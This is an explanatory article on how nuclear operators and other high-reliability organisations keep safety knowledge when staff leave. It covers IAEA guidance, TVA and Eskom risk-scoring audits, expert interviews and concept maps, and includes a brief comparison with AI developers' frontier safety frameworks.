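# Keeping safety knowledge when staff leave: retention and handover in nuclear power, other high-reliability industries and AI developers

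## What an organisation loses when experienced safety staff leave

Knowledge retention is the work an organisation does to keep what its staff know when they retire, resign or move to another job. It is part of knowledge management, the organised effort to identify, record, pass on and keep usable what an organisation's members know. Some nuclear operators have run formal programmes of this kind since about 2000. Other high-reliability industries, such as aviation, face the same problem. These industries run for long periods with very few serious accidents, even though one failure can kill many people. The methods are mostly simple. Managers find out who knows what, interview people before they go, pair experts with successors, write down why rules exist, structure the handover of posts and review changes before making them. Some of these methods may also suit AI developers, which now have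 their own safety rules, written by small teams whose members may leave at short notice.

### Facts, skill and reasons

Departing employees take some simple facts with them, such as which engineer at the pump manufacturer still answers questions, which room holds the old drawings, and when the plant replaced a valve and what fault led to it. If asked, a departing employee can probably write most of this down in a day or two. A successor who never gets these notes can usually piece the information together again, but slowly.

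Skill and judgement are harder to hand over. Before any alarm sounds, an operator with twenty years in a control room may notice that a reading makes no sense, and may be unable to explain how they noticed.

The organisation also loses the reasons behind its rules, including why a limit has the value it has, what its author assumed, and which alternatives the designers tried and gave up. People easily overlook these reasons because they can follow a rule without knowing them. They need the reasons when they want to change the rule or equipment it protects, or when they meet a case the rule's author did not foresee.

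The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and writes safety standards for it, sorts knowledge differently, by whether people have written it down or could. Its *Guide to Knowledge Management Strategies and Approaches in Nuclear Energy Organizations* (2022) describes three kinds. Explicit knowledge is already in documents such as procedures, policies, drawings and specifications. Implicit knowledge is what a person could write down but has not, such as the symptoms of a particular malfunction. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that a person has not written down and may be unable to put fully into words, such as reading a colleague's non-verbal signals or recognising illogical information.

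Comparing the two divisions helps to show how hard each loss is to prevent. Facts are explicit or implicit. Skill is mostly tacit, and the IAEA estimates that a new employee may need several years of close work with the expert to acquire it. Reasons are mostly implicit, since the engineer who set a limit could usually explain it in a page. Losing a reason is therefore fairly easy to prevent, but it is also easy to miss, because the plant runs exactly as before on the day after the engineer leaves. Some reasons also involve a good deal of tacit judgement, such as when an engineer adds a margin because the calculated figure felt thin, and a page of text will capture only some of that judgement.

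No organisation can keep everything its staff know, so retention programmes concentrate on critical knowledge, which is hard to replace and whose loss would harm safety or reliability. A frequently used telephone number is not critical if somebody can look it up again. A few operators, including the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US power utility, devised scores to rank posts by these criteria.

The IAEA locates an organisation's knowledge in its people, its business processes, and its technology together with the documents that describe it. When someone leaves, the organisation loses only the knowledge that person held. A rule written in the procedures remains, but the reason for it may have been known only to the person who left.

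In an invented but ordinary case, a plant's procedures require operators to keep at least four metres of water in the tank that feeds the emergency pumps. The engineer who set the figure had worked out that at lower levels a whirlpool would form at the outlet, and the pumps would draw in air and might fail. The procedure included the figure but not the calculation, which was left in a drawer. Thirty years later the plant fits larger pumps. They draw water faster, so the whirlpool forms in deeper water and four metres is no longer enough, but every shift still checks the level against the old figure and every inspector finds it correct. A maintenance planner who wants to drain more of the tank could just as easily make the opposite mistake by finding no reason for the four metres, assuming the figure is too cautious and persuading the plant to lower it to three.

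A plant with good records of its design basis (the functions its systems must perform and their limiting values) has a fair chance of catching either error. The IAEA similarly says that operators need to understand the existing design basis before they add digital control systems, which many have had to fit into plants whose designers never planned for them. Forgetting the reason for a design choice can therefore do no visible harm for decades, then matter a great deal when somebody modifies the plant.

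### Why nuclear power took this up

Nuclear plants can outlast the careers of the people who run them. They are typically designed to last 30 to 60 years, and the IAEA notes that many operators plan to extend this, in some cases to 80. The time from design to the end of decommissioning may exceed a century. If a working life lasts about 40 years, a plant that runs for 80 will see its whole staff replaced at least twice, and the people who dismantle it will not have met its designers.

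Staff also change, whatever their age, because each phase of a nuclear project employs a different workforce, according to the IAEA's *Knowledge Loss Risk Management in Nuclear Organizations* (2017). Designers are followed by construction firms, then the operator, and eventually decommissioning companies, often under separate contracts and sometimes in different countries. During commissioning, before a plant enters service, engineers test systems and components more thoroughly than anyone is likely to do again, and what they learn helps to explain faults that appear years later. The IAEA says many organisations recognise the value of such earlier experience only late in the operating phase, by which time the commissioning engineers may have been gone for decades.

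Knowledge can also disappear when people stay in the industry but stop doing a particular job. Some countries that once had the skills to build large nuclear facilities built none for years, and now find those skills slow and expensive to recover. Stored knowledge can be lost too. The 2017 IAEA report also warns about successive information systems whose storage formats need constant upgrades.

A wave of departures in the late 1990s and early 2000s led to a programme to address these standing problems. A large part of the first generation of nuclear professionals retired or left at a time when the industry had stopped growing and fewer students wanted to enter it. The IAEA's background paper *Knowledge Management* (2003) reports that US undergraduate enrolment in nuclear engineering fell steeply between 1993 and 2000, then recovered slightly in 2001 and 2002. It also cites a study for the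 Nuclear Energy Institute, the US industry's trade association, that forecast a need for about 90,000 new nuclear workers over ten years. The institute had an interest in more funding and recruits, and about half of the posts were with government and its contractors, so the forecast is a poor measure of what power plants were about to lose.

The German evidence in the same paper seems more telling, because Germany had decided to close its reactors. A national study still found that utilities, regulators and researchers would need nuclear expertise for several more decades, to run the remaining plants, take them apart and look after the waste. A German network of universities and research centres estimated that building expertise from nothing takes three years in industry, five in a regulatory authority, eight in research and ten in university teaching. An organisation that notices a gap only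 when someone retires is therefore years late in starting to train a replacement.

The 2003 IAEA paper describes two problems that need different remedies. The first is a shortage of qualified people, and most of the paper concerns remedies for it, such as university networks, scholarships and research funding. The second, covered briefly near the end, is that retiring employees may hold essential facts and insights that nobody has documented, which the agency calls "skill of the craft". Losing this knowledge can affect safety, particularly when a facility ages or engineers modify it. Recruitment solves the shortage but does little to replace undocumented knowledge, because a plant can fill every vacancy with well-trained graduates who don't know why the tank must hold four metres.

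### The IAEA programme and its legal weight

In June 2002 the IAEA brought together senior experts from universities, industry and government, who agreed unanimously that the agency had an obligation to lead work on preserving nuclear knowledge. Three months later its General Conference, the assembly of its member states, took up their conclusions in Part B of an omnibus resolution, *Strengthening the Agency's Activities Related to Nuclear Science, Technology and Applications* (2002). The member states recognised that preserving and enhancing nuclear knowledge is vital to the safe use of nuclear technology, and noted that the need arises whether or not that use expands. Without placing any duty on operators, they asked the agency's Secretariat to give the matter more attention "within available resources", to help states preserve nuclear education and training, and to report back in a year.

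The emphasis on education in that text reflects the shortage of people. The agency's later work moved closer to the individual post and the individual leaver:

- Since 2004 the IAEA has sent teams on "assist visits" to advise nuclear organisations on managing what their staff know.
- The IAEA's *Risk Management of Knowledge Loss in Nuclear Industry Organizations* (2006) gave managers a process for assessing which departures would hurt most. The agency called the loss of employees with critical knowledge a clear internal threat to safe and reliable operation.
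- The 2017 report updated that process and added case studies from Czech, Russian, American, Ukrainian and Bulgarian operators.
- The 2022 guide is the broadest statement of the approach. It covers regulators, designers, contractors and waste organisations as well as power plants, and in it the agency advises them to build retention into ordinary management processes, because staff tend to treat a separate system as an optional extra.

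The programme is still active. More than 700 people from over 100 countries registered for the IAEA's 2024 conference on the subject, which followed six earlier IAEA conferences. The IAEA has also scheduled a session of its knowledge management school at Texas A&M University for 2 to 6 November 2026. The conference registrations indicate demand, but they are weak evidence of whether plants now lose less knowledge than they did.

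None of this guidance is binding. In both the 2017 report and the 2022 guide, the IAEA describes its advice as expert opinion rather than recommendations agreed by its member states. Its requirements are in a separate set of documents, the IAEA safety standards, which use "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation on how to meet it. The standards bind the IAEA in its own programmes, but their main users are national regulators, and an operator is legally bound by a requirement only if its own country has adopted it.

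The main requirement on this subject in the IAEA's *Leadership and Management for Safety* (2016) is that "the knowledge and the information of the organization shall be managed as a resource." Related paragraphs require senior managers to determine which competences the organisation must keep in-house, and to ensure that staff reach and maintain the competence their jobs need. An organisation that buys a product or service must also know enough to specify it and judge whether it is safe. These requirements imply that somebody must keep critical knowledge. But the quoted sentence does not specify which knowledge, in what form or for how long, so an operator could comply with its wording without recording the reason for any rule.

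The IAEA's *Leadership, Management and Culture for Safety* (2025) contains the agency's current advice on meeting these requirements. It is a draft safety guide that had reached final editing in August 2025 and would replace one from 2006. According to the draft, senior managers should plan for foreseeable retirements and turnover and set up processes that preserve organisational knowledge. Managers should also document decisions that affect safety, in a form that others can trace, and explain to staff why they made them.

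That last recommendation comes closest to preserving the reasons for decisions, though its purpose is to help current staff understand how a decision affects their work. A manager could follow it by explaining a decision well at a meeting, but the explanation would be lost once the people who heard it left. The draft also covers tacit knowledge less fully than its predecessor. The 2006 guide, as the IAEA quotes it, told senior managers to capture tacit knowledge and convert it to explicit knowledge where appropriate, but the corresponding list in the draft omits this.

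### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy for the most capable ("frontier") models of the day. It sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what safeguards it then applies. Its rules, thresholds and commitments are often conditional. For example, if tests show that a model could give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon, the company will restrict access or tighten security before release. A fairly small number of specialists debate what counts as serious help, which test measures it, what score crosses the line and which results to discount. They have no long operating record to draw on, and a published policy can state what they decided without explaining why. A successor who finds a threshold with no reason attached is like the planner with the water tank, unable to tell whether a new kind of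 model has made the threshold too lax or whether relaxing it would be harmless. Nuclear employers can see most retirements coming years ahead, whereas an AI researcher may resign with a few weeks' notice, and a company can rewrite its framework several times while a utility builds one reactor. AI developers therefore have less time to ask about the reasons for a threshold, but the person who knows them is much more likely to be alive and easy to contact.

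## Finding the knowledge most at risk

Before a plant can keep critical knowledge, its managers have to find out who holds it. They cannot interview every employee in depth, and colleagues or manuals could supply most of what most employees know. An audit starts with a few quick questions about every post, and managers save the long interviews for posts where a departure would do harm. The IAEA calls this a knowledge loss risk assessment. Operators in several countries have adapted the IAEA's version, which was developed from one that a US utility began using in 1999.

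### The Tennessee Valley Authority's three questions

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) runs three nuclear plants as well as coal plants and dams. According to IAEA lecture slides from 2011, it shrank from 53,000 employees in 1980 to fewer than 13,400 in 2006, and hired very few beginners in that time. The cuts also removed the understudies who used to learn specialists' jobs by working alongside them. TVA's *Knowledge Retention*, an undated overview of its retention process, forecast that 30 to 40 per cent of the remaining staff might leave within five years, mostly to retire. Training a replacement took two to four years for many of its power plant jobs.

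TVA asked its line managers three questions, which it shortened to "What?", "So what?" and "Now what?":

1. What knowledge are we about to lose?
2. What would the loss of each item do to the business?
3. What can we do about each item?

To answer the first question, managers needed to know who was leaving and when, so TVA asked its staff in a voluntary survey. Employees had some reason to be wary, since anyone who names a date may fear losing a promotion or being forced out early. According to *How to plug your company's brain drain*, a July 2006 Fortune article, only about 40 per cent replied in the first year. TVA then campaigned to persuade staff that their answers were not binding, and the response rate rose to 80 per cent in the second year and later to almost 100 per cent. TVA's own paper gives a rate of about 80 per cent, and adds that the company used the dates to plan recruitment,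 not to make decisions about individuals.

Managers also estimated how critical each post was. TVA combined this estimate with the retirement date to decide which posts to examine more closely, then interviewed the people in those posts and their supervisors to list what they knew.

Such lists are long, so managers used the second question to shorten them. For every item, they asked how important it was, how soon it would be lost, how hard it was to pass on, and what it would cost to recover if lost. TVA then knew which items it could ignore, which it could fix with little effort, and which needed urgent or unusual action.

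Managers can answer the third question by documenting the knowledge, training a successor, or arranging to borrow an expert from another plant or from retirement. They can also eliminate the need for the knowledge. In TVA's example, "Lee" is the last person who can repair an ancient piece of equipment, and replacing the equipment may make more sense than replacing Lee's knowledge.

TVA had assessed more than 2,000 positions by the time it wrote the paper, and it describes three of the people involved:

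- "Byron", a steamfitter foreman, could judge whether a feedwater pipe was corroding on the inside by tapping it with a particular wrench in a particular place and listening. TVA asked him to coach several colleagues and filmed him performing the tests.
- "Donna" had for years been the expert on several critical reports that the head office prepared only once a year. She turned out to have detailed files, checklists and precedents, so she only needed to pass them to her successor and explain them.
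- "Ron", a systems engineer, so impressed the plant managers that they worried about losing him. When TVA looked more closely, it found two or three other engineers who knew each of his systems nearly as well.

Ron's case is probably the most useful of the three. Without the audit, TVA might have spent months of an expert's time copying knowledge that it already had in several places. Byron's skill, by contrast, was one that a manager would never find by reading job descriptions.

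However, TVA chose these examples itself and called its results preliminary. It did not report whether Byron's colleagues learned to hear corrosion or how Ron's colleagues coped without him. Fortune wrote that 32 per cent of the workforce had retired and been replaced over five years without any real trouble in operations, but it gave no incident figures, and ordinary training could explain much of that success.

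### Mapping what a unit can do

An audit that begins with current staff cannot reveal a skill that none of them has. The IAEA therefore recommended in its 2017 report that managers also work from the top down. They list the organisation's goals, the processes that serve each goal and the competences that each process needs. Then they fill in a matrix for each unit, showing how many people it needs with each competence and how many it has.

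The IAEA's example is a unit of five people that runs a full-scope simulator, a replica control room for training operators. Employee 1, who covers reactor systems, is about to retire. Employee 3 covers reactor systems and licensing and will move to another job in four months. Employee 4, an expert who covers turbines, electrical systems and licensing, will move in six months. The table below shows how many people remain once all three have gone.

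| Competence | People needed | Available now | Available after the three departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Turbine | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Electrical | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Licensing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Instrumentation and control | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The last column of the IAEA's own version of the table gives one person for reactor systems, but both people who cover them are on the list of leavers, so the figure should apparently be zero. Scoring individuals would miss the gap in the last row. The unit needs three people for instrumentation and control and already has none, so there is no expert to interview and the remedy is to recruit or train.

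The matrix can also make a unit look better staffed than it is. The IAEA tells managers to assume that each person covers one competence, yet its example counts Employee 4 three times. If each person counted only once, five people could fill at most five of the ten places. A manager who counts people more than once should at least check how many rows depend on the same person.

### Scoring people and posts

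The second level of the IAEA method scores each employee from 1 to 5 on two factors. The attrition risk factor measures how soon the organisation expects the person to leave, using either a date the employee has given or an estimate from age and length of service. The position risk factor measures how critical, unique and hard to replace the knowledge in the post is. The employee's manager assigns this score, considering the job description as well as informal roles, troubleshooting and duties during outages (planned shutdowns for refuelling and maintenance).

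| Score | Attrition risk factor: expected departure | Position risk factor: knowledge in the post |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | This calendar year or the next fiscal year | Critical, unique and undocumented; specific to the site or organisation; 3–5 years of training and experience; no ready replacement |
| 4 | Within the third calendar year from now | Critical; some documents or limited duplication at other sites; 2–4 years of focused training and experience |
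| 3 | Within the fourth calendar year | Important; documented or known to others on site; recruits can learn it in 1–2 years |
| 2 | Within the fifth calendar year | Procedural or not critical to the mission; clear, current procedures; less than 1 year of training |
| 1 | Within the sixth calendar year or later | Common; outside recruits need little extra training |

Managers multiply the two scores to get a total risk factor between 1 and 25, and the total sets the priority:

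- **20–25:** act immediately, with a dated plan for replacing the person and keeping what they know.
- **16–19:** plan how and when to recruit and train a replacement. Only 4 × 4 falls in this band.
- **10–15:** look ahead to how the organisation will fill the post or cover its work.
- **1–9:** note what the post does and decide whether it will need a replacement.

A sample assessment from TVA's Sequoyah plant, dated November 2004, scored a mechanical engineer who analysed the plant's piping with software that only Sequoyah used. He was due to leave soon, so his attrition factor was 5. His supervisor rated the position at 4, probably because two people in the corporate office had used the software and a colleague was already learning it. The product, 20, was high enough to require a knowledge retention plan, which lists what the organisation must keep from one person, with an action, an owner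 and a date for each item.

The supervisor also estimated that a graduate engineer could become proficient in about six months but would need two years on the job to answer urgent questions quickly. The time needed to replace someone therefore depends on whether the plant needs someone who can do routine work or someone who can help in an emergency. The IAEA's criteria do not specify which standard to use, so two careful managers could give the same post different scores.

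The IAEA warned of a more predictable error, in which managers often rate high performers as holders of unique and critical knowledge, and said that a team should correct such ratings. *Risk management of knowledge loss in nuclear industry organisations* (Boyles, Kirschnick and colleagues, 2009) had given the same warning in almost the same words. Ed Boyles helped to develop TVA's process, and three of his co-authors worked for the IAEA, so both warnings draw largely on the same experience. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than two independent warnings would be.

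Another able engineer can restore the speed and reliability lost when a star engineer leaves, but an undocumented fact about one plant's cables may be lost permanently. Managers understandably overlook this difference, because when they imagine a star engineer leaving, they think of everything that will get slower and worse.

The IAEA slides illustrate the difference by comparing two TVA specialists. One dealt with vibration, fatigue and fracture in structures at every nuclear site, including the containments and fuel racks, and represented TVA on industry groups. The other dealt with wiring and cables. By the IAEA's criteria, the cable specialist should get the higher position score, because nobody else at TVA could work out why a cable had failed, while two peers had most of the structural specialist's expertise. Many managers would worry more about the structural specialist if they considered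 only the subject matter.

The IAEA asks the plant's management team to review the scores together to correct inflated ratings. A manager from another department can ask who else does the work, which the employee's own manager may never have checked. The IAEA says experience has shown this review to be important for accurate ratings, but gives no figures for how many ratings change. The review is also better at lowering scores than at raising them, because managers can challenge the score of someone they all know but are unlikely to speak up for a quiet technician whose knowledge none of them has noticed.

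The IAEA offers a self-assessment that may help with the technician and takes less of an expert's time than a full audit. Employees grade their own knowledge from 1 (documented and known to several colleagues) to 5 (undocumented and known to nobody else in the industry). The IAEA admits that some critical steps become so habitual that the people who perform them no longer recognise them as critical, so a manager still has to read the answers and follow up.

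### Testing the formula

Multiplying the two scores can rank people in the wrong order, even when the scores are ordinary. The method looks reasonable because a risk is usually the chance of a loss times its size.

Suppose a specialist would take three years to replace and has given no leaving date. She scores 5 for position and 1 for attrition, which are multiplied to give a total of 5, in the lowest band. A colleague will retire this year, but a successor could learn his job in six months. He scores 2 for position and 5 for attrition, giving a total of 10, one band higher. A manager who follows the totals will deal with the colleague first.

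The expected loss can instead be worked out in months, as the chance that a person leaves in the coming year multiplied by the months it takes to replace them:

- The colleague is certain to go, so his expected loss is 1 × 6 = 6 months.
- If the specialist has a 20 per cent chance of leaving, hers is 0.2 × 36 = 7.2 months.

The order reverses, and the plant should start with the specialist. The 20 per cent is an assumption for this example. The two expected losses are equal when her chance of leaving is one in six. At a plant where only one such specialist in twenty resigns each year, the expected loss from her leaving is 1.8 months, and the IAEA's formula gives the right order for that year.

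Most of the problem comes from the position scale. If her chance of leaving is 20 per cent, the attrition scores happen to be in the correct proportion, because his certain departure is five times as likely as hers. But her post takes six times as long to refill as his and gets only two and a half times the score. Scores from 1 to 5 rank posts but do not measure how far apart they are, so multiplying two such scores can easily mislead.

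The case for prioritising the specialist is stronger over a longer period. Her successor needs three years of training, so her chance of leaving within three years matters more than her chance of leaving within one. If she has a 20 per cent chance of leaving each year, her three-year chance is about 49 per cent and the expected loss is nearly 18 months. Even if the annual chance is 5 per cent, the three-year chance is about 14 per cent and the expected loss is about 5 months, close to the colleague's 6.

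Counting months is itself crude, because it treats every month without a competent person as equally harmful. The formula is even less accurate if the specialist's absence would be more dangerous than her colleague's, as it probably would be for a post with a position score of 5.

TVA's scores suggest that this problem occurs in practice. The IAEA slides reproduce the company's 2007 results, which cover 11,816 posts. Only 12 posts scored 20 or more. Of the 48 posts with a position factor of 5, 30 had holders with an attrition factor of 1, so they scored 5 and fell in the lowest band. Another 65 posts had a position factor of 2 but scored 10, because their holders had an attrition factor of 5, which in this version of the scale meant a departure within two years. A manager working down the list by total score would reach all 65 of these posts before any of the 30 with a position factor of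 5.

The IAEA method has an extra rule to address this. Managers should write a retention plan for anyone with a position factor of 5, whatever the total, since such people may be promoted, transfer or resign. On TVA's 2007 figures, this rule would have added 39 plans to the 12 that high totals required. The resulting 51 plans would have covered fewer than one post in 200, which seems a modest workload.

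The fix does not cover people whose position factor is one point lower. TVA had 226 posts with a position factor of 4 and an attrition factor of 1, which gave each a total score of only 4, although by the IAEA's criteria each replacement would need two to four years of training and experience. A post that takes three years to refill fits the description of both a 4 and a 5, so a manager's choice of position factor can decide whether the plant prepares for a departure at all.

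The attrition scale suits a workforce that mostly retires on dates the employer can foresee. If most leavers resign at a few weeks' notice, as AI researchers may, nearly everyone will have an attrition factor of 1 until it is too late to do much, and the total will just repeat the position factor.

### What operators found

The cost of acting on an audit depends on how many people it flags. The table compares TVA's results with those from several plants in the 2017 IAEA report.

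| Operator | Assessed | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TVA (US), 2007 | 11,816 posts | 48 with a position factor of 5 | 0.4% |
| Palo Verde (US), 2013 | 2,254 employees | 20 at high risk | 0.9% |
| South Ukraine, three departments | 1,275 employees | 30 key experts | 2.4% |
| Kozloduy (Bulgaria), 2016 | 225 employees | 58 needing some action | 26% |

These shares are not directly comparable, because each operator used its own definition. Kozloduy's figure is high mainly because it includes 44 people who needed only medium-term measures, such as a training programme. Five of its staff, about 2 per cent, needed urgent action. In general, a plant can ask a few questions about everyone and then concentrate on a few dozen people.

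The counts are less reliable as a measure of change over time. Palo Verde began its audits in response to poor plant performance and closer attention from regulators. It rated 10 employees as high risk in 2009 and 36 in 2010, while its workforce shrank slightly. Critical knowledge is unlikely to have become so much rarer in one year. More likely, managers changed how they rated people or got better at spotting the risk. The later fall to 20 could likewise reflect successful handovers or more lenient scoring.

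In its pilot, the South Ukraine plant found the most urgent cases in technical support, where individual experts looked after particular systems and the procedures were unclear. Control-room operators, whose mistakes could matter most, needed the audit least because they had trained reserves, fully defined procedures and systematic training. An organisation that audits only its most prominent safety posts could therefore miss much of the knowledge it is at risk of losing.

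The South Ukraine team also concluded that one position score should not cover both the importance of a post and the rarity of what its holder knows. A shift supervisor's post is critical whoever fills it, so the plant needs a reserve of qualified people. An ordinary maintenance post may be held by the only person who understands an old switchboard, in which case somebody needs to learn from that person.

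Kozloduy scores position, personal expertise and likelihood of resignation separately, each from 0 to 10, and counts unplanned as well as planned resignations. In principle, this covers specialists who have given no leaving date. But the IAEA report does not explain the algorithm that turns the three scores into a percentage, so an outsider cannot check whether it ranks these specialists correctly. ČEZ, the Czech operator, adds a score for how useful the knowledge will be in future, which should stop managers from preserving knowledge of equipment that the plant is about to scrap.

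### How Eskom made the audit compulsory

The IAEA can only advise operators to carry out these audits. Both its 2017 report and Boyles and colleagues acknowledge that implementation is often the weak point. Eskom, the South African state-owned utility that runs the Koeberg nuclear plant, tried to address this by making the method a company rule. Its *Knowledge Loss Risk Management* standard, revised in August 2023, applies to its whole nuclear operating unit, while the 2021 version covered only the engineers. The rule is internal and did not need the national nuclear regulator's approval.

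Eskom's managers must give every employee an attrition factor, a position factor and a total, and record them in a departmental register. They update the register each year, and the head of department authorises it. Anyone with a total of 11 or more, or a position factor of 3 or more, must have an interview and a plan in which each action has an owner and a due date. Departments had six months to comply, and Eskom checks compliance through self-assessments and quality audits. The approach also covers outside suppliers, as far as their contracts and intellectual property allow.

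Eskom also changed how managers set the position factor. They rate how critical the knowledge is and how unique it is, each on a five-level scale, and a grid converts the two ratings into a score from 1 to 4. Only 4 of the grid's 25 squares give a 3 or a 4, all for very significant or mission-critical knowledge that takes at least two years to acquire. Even mission-critical knowledge scores only 1 or 2 if other staff hold it and a new person could learn it within two years. This should make it harder to overrate a star employee, because the manager has to state how many other people know the same things.

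Eskom's threshold of 3 is therefore stricter than it looks, and corresponds roughly to a 4 or 5 on the IAEA scale. TVA had 379 such posts in 2007, about 3 per cent of the total, which gives a rough idea of how much work an operator would take on by adopting the same rule.

An employee with a position factor of 2 can score at most 10, so everyone who reaches 11 has a position factor of at least 3. The rule's two conditions therefore amount to one, a position factor of at least 3. The leaving date affects how urgently managers should act, but no longer determines whether they interview someone. This rule handles specialists with no leaving date better than the IAEA's fix does, because it also covers people just below the top score.

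The standard contradicts itself on these people. A specialist with a position factor of 4 and no leaving date has a total of 4. One clause requires a plan for her because of her position factor, but the next makes action optional for anyone with a total of 10 or less. An employee with a position factor of 3 and no leaving date has a total of 3, which an appendix classes as acceptable, with no action required. A manager could follow the more lenient wording and still claim to comply. Eskom could fix this by limiting both exemptions to employees whose position factor is below 3.

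## Passing on what experts know: interviews and mentoring pairs

Once an audit has identified the people whose departure would do harm, managers can interview them and record the answers, or pair them with successors. Interviews work well for passing on facts and reasons. Successors learn skills mostly by working alongside the expert, although a good interviewer can put more of a skill into words than the expert could alone.

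Utilities were slow to take this step. *Thanks for the Memories* (Hylko, 2005), a conference paper on capturing expert knowledge in the energy industry, cites a survey of utility managers and supervisors by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research body. Nearly 92 per cent expected the loss of unique expertise to cause a problem within five years, but only 30 per cent said their organisation was planning how to keep it.

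### How a retention interview runs

A supervisor can conduct the interview, but the IAEA says many plants use a trained elicitor, who specialises in drawing out what experts have not written down. The South Ukraine plant used a psychologist from its training centre to moderate interviews. According to Hylko, the interviewer should also know the technical field, because otherwise the expert has to decide what is worth recording, and experts often don't realise that they know anything unusual. The expert's supervisor knows the field, but the expert may be less frank with someone who writes their appraisals. An engineer from another department might be a reasonable compromise.

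Under the IAEA's interview guide, the first conversation is short. Experts leave out standard skills, such as an electrician's ability to read a blueprint. If a list already exists, they say where to find it. They describe what they know but not how to do it, because the interviewer will come back for the detail once managers have decided which items matter. For each major item, the expert says whether anyone has written it down, who else knows it, how long it takes to learn, and what would probably happen if nobody knew it.

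The guide has four groups of questions, which the Tennessee Valley Authority also used:

- With general questions, the interviewer finds out what the expert thinks is important. For example, what would they tell a replacement if they had to leave suddenly and had one day for the briefing? What did they have to learn the hard way?
- With task questions, the interviewer lists the equipment and special tools that the job involves, and asks which of them a new employee should learn first.
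- With fact questions, the interviewer finds out where the spares and drawings are, which supplier can repair a device, and whom to call for a quick decision.
- With pattern-recognition questions, the interviewer asks which signs precede a failure, which shortcuts lead to a quick diagnosis, and which worrying noises are in fact routine.

Several questions overlap on purpose, so that something the expert forgets in one context may come up in another.

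None of the questions is directly about why a rule exists. The closest is a fact question about where to find drawings, design data and calculations. It might have prompted the engineer who set the water tank's four-metre limit to mention the calculation in the drawer, but only if he thought of it. An interviewer could easily also ask which limits the expert would worry about if someone proposed changing them, and why.

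Employees who resign may not have time for a long interview. The IAEA suggests that their manager hand them its self-assessment form as soon as they give notice and ask them to describe up to five major tasks. If the employee has died or been dismissed, the supervisor fills in as much of the form as possible, so it contains only what the supervisor already knew.

### From answers to a plan

The manager turns the most important answers into a knowledge retention plan. In the IAEA's example, Mary designed a client database and is the expert on it. By 30 July, she must write up-to-date documentation and her colleague Mike must complete a course in the database software. Mary then trains Mike on the database itself by 30 September. Both include these tasks in their performance reviews, which gives Mary some protection if other work competes for her time.

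The plan for the Sequoyah piping engineer, whose software no other plant used, was more demanding. His supervisor had to choose a replacement by December 2004. The replacement would take outside courses in piping analysis, learn the software on the job, carry out trial tasks under the engineer's direction and qualify by September 2005. Meanwhile, the two would build a reference library of handbooks, procedures and criteria. The engineer, the human resources manager and the site vice-president reviewed the plan within nine days of its date.

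The schedule allowed about ten months from plan to qualification. The supervisor estimated that this was enough time to learn routine analysis but well short of the time needed to learn to answer urgent questions quickly. The colleague who was already learning the software took the job, which reduced the shortfall.

The plan set firm dates for choosing the replacement, finishing the courses and completing the library. It gave the date for the software training and the trial tasks only as "ongoing", so nobody could tell from the plan whether they were late, even though these were the actions most likely to pass on the engineer's judgement.

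### Taking an expert back through an incident

An experienced operator who is asked how she knows a reading is wrong may well answer "experience". The critical decision method avoids such general questions by starting from a real event. *Critical Decision Method*, a page on psychologist Gary Klein's own site, dates the method to 1988, when he developed it with Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco during a study of fireground commanders for the US Army Research Institute. Hylko's account for the energy industry draws on a 1998 paper by Robert Hoffman and two colleagues.

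The interviewer first learns the basics of the field from documents, site visits and informal conversations. A session then has six steps:

1. The expert chooses an incident from their own experience in which their decision changed the outcome or the problem stretched their skill.
2. The expert tells the whole story, and the interviewer asks few questions or none.
3. The interviewer retells the story in the expert's own words. The expert corrects it and usually adds details.
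4. Together they build a timeline and mark the points at which the expert made a decision or could have acted differently.
5. The interviewer goes through the story again, asking at each decision what the expert saw, heard or smelled, what they were trying to achieve, and what other options they had. This step can take an hour or more.
6. The interviewer changes the facts. Would a novice have noticed the same thing? What mistakes could someone have made here, and why?

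A session usually takes about two hours, or longer if the incident was complicated.

Suppose the operator chooses a night when the flow reading fell and she called an instrument technician instead of stopping the pump. When the interviewer asks what she was looking at, she remembers that the pump's motor was still drawing its normal current. A real loss of flow would normally have changed the current too, so she suspected the gauge. She had never put this into words, but a successor can now learn to compare the two readings.

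Hylko reports that the warning signs experts describe in such sessions often differ from those in plant manuals and are often more useful. The manuals mostly describe what happens after something has failed, while experts notice changes in colour, movement or sound before an alarm goes off. Hylko does not say how often this happened or whether successors who learned the signs caught more faults.

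The method's reliability figures are good. When experts recalled the same events after three days, three months and five months, their accounts agreed by more than 80 per cent. Independent interviewers who analysed the material agreed by more than 85 per cent. But Hylko's recall figure measures agreement after the researchers had cleared up confusion about the order of events, so the original accounts may have agreed less. Consistent accounts can also be inaccurate, because an expert who acted on instinct might settle on a tidy explanation and repeat it five months later.

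Experts in busy jobs sometimes realise halfway through describing an incident that they have merged two nights in memory. The interviewer can then build a timeline of a typical shift instead, although this probably leaves out the unusual details that made the incident worth discussing.

For hands-on work, Hylko suggests that the expert perform the task on real equipment or a mock-up while thinking aloud. EPRI has combined several such techniques into a process for utilities. Staff identify valuable knowledge, choose tools to capture it, and produce material others can use. EPRI (2007) describes applying the process to an expert named Blick, using a model of decision-making in which experts recognise a situation as familiar and act accordingly. EPRI was promoting its own product, so its claim that the tools were unique in the industry deserves some caution.

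### Concept maps and recordings

A concept map is a diagram in which ideas are connected by lines labelled to show how they are related. An expert can often correct a map faster than a page of text, because a missing or wrong connection is easy to see. One map, which appears in both Hylko's paper and Control Global's *Capturing and implementing undocumented knowledge*, connects the decontamination of a nuclear plant to tools, procedures, component design, and staff training and supervision. Users can attach photographs, sounds or further maps to each idea.

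*Knowledge modeling for the preservation of institutional memory* (Coffey and Hoffman, 2003) describes a method that repeats the steps of setting the scope, questioning the expert, drawing up the results and checking them. Repeating them helps because experts often remember what they left out only when they see the draft.

A high-level concept map can show that supervision affects clean-up, but a new supervisor needs more detail to know what to do. Someone also has to use the map. Dister (2016), in *Eliciting, Representing, and Evaluating Adult Knowledge*, notes that after nearly two decades of collecting such maps from experts, relatively little research had examined how organisations used them. Dister's own pilot also used concept maps to assess how well other professionals understood a subject, which gives organisations one reason to return to them.

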